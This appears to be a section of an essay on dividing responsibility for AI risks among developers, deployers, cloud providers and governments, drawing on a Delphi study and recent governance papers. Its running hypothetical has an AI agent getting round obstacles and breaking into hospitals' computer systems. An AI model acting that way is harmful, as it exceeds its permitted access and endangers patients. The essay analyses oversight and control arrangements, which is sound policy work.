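Infrastructure providers, which include cloud providers, were the least vulnerable group, with a median of 2 for most risks. Their responsibility is less clear, because Saeri and colleagues call it "comparatively low" in one passage and moderate to high for many risks in another. Both descriptions could fit ratings around 3, which are low only compared with a developer's 4 or 5. But the second passage also calls users' responsibility moderate to high for many risks, while the results describe it as moderate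 at most, so "comparatively low" is probably the safer description for infrastructure providers.

The experts disagreed widely about how responsible infrastructure providers are. One, writing about discrimination, did not see how a provider could be responsible for anything unless people were willing to give up their privacy. Another considered providers highly responsible because they decide which models and safety checks to offer and at what price, and many smaller developers just switch on the provider's checks and trust them. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreements about responsibility largely normative. More data won't settle whether a supplier is responsible, because that depends on how much remote causes should count and where liability should fall.

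The category also combines firms that supply computing power with firms that supply data, and a single rating is unlikely to be right for both. In the hospital case, the cloud provider can close the developer's account, but a firm that sold the developer training text can't shut anything down.

A bigger problem is that the researchers asked for a single responsibility score but defined responsibility as three things: an actor's obligation to lead efforts against a risk, its capability to address the risk, and its causal influence on the harm. A cloud provider that could easily help but contributed little to the harm might get a 3, and so might a small deployer that contributed a lot but has few skills. A regulator could ask the provider to act straight away but might have to help the deployer first.

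The study is therefore good evidence that informed people look first to developers and governments, but much weaker evidence about how to divide the work among everyone else. It also didn't cover which precautions work, so a rating of 5 doesn't show that developers can do what the experts expect of them. The choice of experts may have affected the ratings too. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, while 57% claimed expertise in governance failures, and people with that expertise may be more likely than others to think that governments should act.

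### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

When several actors in a supply chain could each reduce a danger, each can reasonably expect another to deal with it. Suppose an AI agent is capable of breaking into hospitals' computer systems. The developer assumes that the deployer will restrict the agent's internet access. The deployer assumes that the developer has trained the agent not to break into things, and the hospitals assume that no company would be allowed to sell a product that attacks hospitals. If they all rely on these assumptions, nobody prevents the break-in. Investigators may then find that all of them contributed to it, but none did enough to take the blame.

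Responsibility can also be unclear within a large company, where hundreds of engineers might each assume that a colleague has checked the system for stopping an AI. Reed and colleagues point to British financial regulation, which explicitly makes individual managers responsible for foreseeing and controlling risks. An AI law could similarly require a developer to name the executive who must keep its stop system working.

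### One bearer, separate tasks or overlapping checks

| Arrangement | In the hospital case | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary bearer | The developer answers for the whole risk | Everyone knows who must act | The developer can't see or control everything |
| Separate duties for separate tasks | The developer tests, the deployer sets permissions, the hospitals install updates | Duties match knowledge and control | Dangers between the tasks belong to nobody |
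| Overlapping duties | The developer, the deployer and an auditor all look for the same danger | One can catch what another missed | Each may rely on the others |

The primary bearer of a duty needn't do all the work itself. The main contractor on a building site can be responsible for safety while specialists do the wiring. But this works only if the primary bearer can tell the others what to do. The developer can write safety conditions into its contract with the deployer and cut off the deployer if it breaks them. The developer has no such power over the 1,000 hospitals and may not know which of them run old software.

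Separate duties avoid this difficulty by giving each actor work it understands. One expert in the Delphi study divided responsibility for the risk of weapons and cyberattacks roughly this way, putting deployers first because they run the networks, hold the keys and respond to incidents. The expert also expected general-purpose developers and infrastructure providers to secure what they supply.

However, the danger comes from combining the agent's tendency to get round obstacles with its internet access, and the developer and the deployer could each do their own job without testing that combination. Someone must therefore be given that task. The deployer is the natural choice because it connects the agent to the internet, provided the developer is required to tell it what the earlier tests found.

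With overlapping duties, several actors look for the same danger. Suppose the developer, the deployer and an independent auditor each have a 20% chance of missing the agent's tendency to break into networks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

This protection disappears if the deployer and the auditor only read the developer's test report. They will then miss whatever the developer missed, and the chance goes back to 20%. It also disappears if each of them takes less care because the others are checking. If each now has a 60% chance of missing the danger, the chance that all three miss it is

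0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%,

so three careless checks are slightly worse than one careful check.

Saeri and colleagues note that shared responsibility can provide "defense in depth" or become an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility but none is accountable for it. They would leave primary responsibility with developers and governance bodies and treat everyone else's safeguards as additional layers. This is sensible, but the additional layers need to be independent of the developers' and governance bodies' own safeguards.

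Overlapping duties are most troublesome when only one person needs to act. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

Companies may also have a financial reason to wait, a situation the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose several firms notice that the agent is attacking hospitals. The firms are alike, can't consult one another and care only about their own costs. Warning the hospitals would cost a firm $10,000 in staff time, but every firm would lose $100,000 if nobody gave a warning.

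A firm does equally well by warning or staying silent when the chance that all the others stay silent is 10%, because 10% of $100,000 is $10,000. If there are *n* firms and each stays silent with probability *q*, the stable outcome is therefore

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1,

and the chance that nobody gives a warning is *q*ⁿ.

| Firms that notice the attack | Chance that a given firm stays silent | Chance that nobody warns |
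|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% |
| 10 | 77% | 8% |

The hospitals are safest when only one firm has noticed the attack and knows that it is the only one. Real firms don't calculate this way, and some would warn the hospitals out of decency. But a law can easily remove the guesswork by naming the firm that must warn them.

### Back-up duties

If a rule makes only one firm responsible, no one else has to act when that firm fails to. A back-up duty, which arises when the first responsible actor fails to act, addresses this without leaving the others to guess who will step in. For example, a rule could give the developer 30 minutes from the first alert to stop the agent and warn the hospitals. If the agent were still running after that, the cloud provider would have to shut down the machines it runs on. If the hospitals had heard nothing after an hour, the national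 cyber security agency would have to warn them.

A back-up has to know when to step in. The cloud provider can see whether the machines are still running, but the agency can't tell that a warning is missing unless someone has told it about the attack. The developer would therefore have to alert both at the start.

The back-up agency also has to prepare long before anyone else fails, because it needs night staff and an up-to-date list of hospital contacts. The Australian agency that checked its public mailbox once a day would have missed the deadline.

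The first actor may do nothing if it can rely on another to step in. Suppose testing the agent would cost the developer $3 million, and the government will pay an auditor $4 million to do it if the developer doesn't. If taxpayers bear the cost, the developer saves $3 million by skipping the tests. If the government bills the developer and adds a fine, skipping them costs the developer more than $4 million. The bill and fine work only if the developer can pay them, so a government might ask for a deposit in advance.

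Sometimes no other actor can do a task that the responsible one neglects. For example, an auditor can't test a model that the developer refuses to hand over. But the government can forbid the model's release until the developer cooperates, which protects hospitals exposed to the risk without anyone else having to do the developer's work.

### What governments are for

Experts in the Delphi study disagreed about what it means for a government to be responsible for an AI risk. One, writing about fraud, thought that calling governance bodies responsible for AI risks was like calling judges responsible for crimes, because a governance body's job is to make somebody else address the risk. Another held governance bodies even more responsible than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. The two views are compatible, because a government can be responsible for making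 sure that somebody tests the agent without having to test it itself.

In the hospital case, a government would pass a law specifying who must test the agent and who must warn the hospitals. It would enforce these duties through inspections, fines and the power to block a release. It would also hold some of the back-up duties.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' summary of the Delphi study, compares AI with aviation and nuclear power. In those industries, as in AI, the public is most at risk while manufacturers and regulators have most of the responsibility, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to act. The researchers consider such arrangements for AI new or missing, although the American state laws and the EU's AI Act have begun to provide some.

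Governments may be bad at all three jobs. They depend on developers for much of what they know about new models, and they may struggle to hire people who can tell whether a safety argument is sound. Funding and independent auditors can make governments more competent. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, also helps.

A lack of will is harder to remedy. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition makes precautions costly for developers, which gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governments, the two groups that the experts considered most responsible, could therefore fail together. If nobody takes new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 14% to 17% for both competitive dynamics and failures of governance. These figures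 are the opinions of AI risk specialists, who tend to give higher figures than good general forecasters do, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

A back-up is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the actor it replaces, just as an auditor adds little by rereading the developer's report. It is therefore safer to divide the power to act among several bodies than to give it all to one government agency. Courts can let victims sue without the regulator's agreement, and a country can refuse to let a developer sell its agent there. These protections are incomplete because, as MIT notes, most laws apply within one country, and a dangerous model elsewhere may still threaten everyone.

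Even if a government is unwilling to act, it still has its duties, including those under human-rights law, and the developer still has a duty to hold back a dangerous agent.

### Splitting authority between developers and deployers

Two proposals from 2026 would divide duties between those who build AI systems and the businesses that use them. Reed and colleagues address regulated activities, such as a bank's use of an AI agent. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but have regulators consider its suppliers as well. Each party's share of responsibility would depend on what it contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent the harm.

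*Final Authority in AI Governance* divides authority by the kind of decision. The developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release and who may use its most dangerous abilities. The deployer decides whether an agent may take a particular action. A bank, for example, decides whether its agent may send a confidential document to an outside law firm. The developer can't make that decision well because it doesn't know whether the bank has approved the firm.

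| | Reed and colleagues | *Final Authority in AI Governance* |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes first? | The regulated business that uses the agent | The developer for release, the deployer for particular actions |
| Main reason | Regulators already hold that business responsible, though its suppliers help to create the risk | Whoever bears the consequences of an action should decide on it |
| In the hospital case | The customer that asked for data, if it is a regulated business, with further duties for the deployer and developer | The developer approves the agent, and the deployer approves what it does |

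Reed and colleagues' four considerations don't obviously support placing duties on the user first. In the hospital case, the customer only asked for some data. It knew less about the danger than the developer or the deployer, had less control over it and could have done less to prevent it. Starting with the user is convenient for a bank regulator, which already supervises the bank and may have no power over a foreign developer. The case for it is much weaker when the customer isn't regulated.

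*Final Authority in AI Governance* relies on the idea that the deployer bears the consequences. This is usually true when an agent leaks the deployer's own documents or breaks its payment system. But when an agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the patients bear the consequences, and the deployer may lose very little. The paper criticises giving developers "authority without consequence", and that criticism would also apply to the deployer here. Liability could transfer some of the cost to the deployer, but hospitals would still need protection from the deployer's decisions.

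A deployer also can't approve an action that it doesn't see in advance. The paper accepts that companies will intercept some of their agents' actions and only reconstruct others later. If an agent devises its own way round an obstacle and breaks into a system, the company could easily discover it too late. The paper cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Giving these officers the final decision would help only if they could also enforce it.

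The paper compares developers and deployers on six criteria for holding authority and finds that deployers do better on five. This is not very surprising, because most of the criteria concern what businesses need, such as whether approvals still work when a company changes software. Developers do better at seeing dangerous new abilities early, which is the most important criterion for the hospitals.

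Existing rules and guidance also divide the duties, but in different ways. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act gives more responsibility to developers, which must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, while deployers must assign and carry out that oversight. Voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST and a framework from Singapore give more responsibility to the organisation that uses the system.

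The developer and the deployer also need a rule for when they disagree. The paper would give the developer an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. A more cautious rule would let either of them stop the agent and require both to agree before it does anything dangerous. When two parties share a duty to warn, each may leave it to the other and no warning gets sent. This rule avoids that problem because the agent stays switched off if each waits for the other. If each would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 4%.

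The cost is that they would also block more harmless actions. If each wrongly refuses 10% of these, together they refuse

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%.

Double approval suits the release of a new agent, or its connection to someone else's systems, better than everyday work inside the deployer's own network. A business that used its agent to send routine documents wouldn't tolerate double approval for long.
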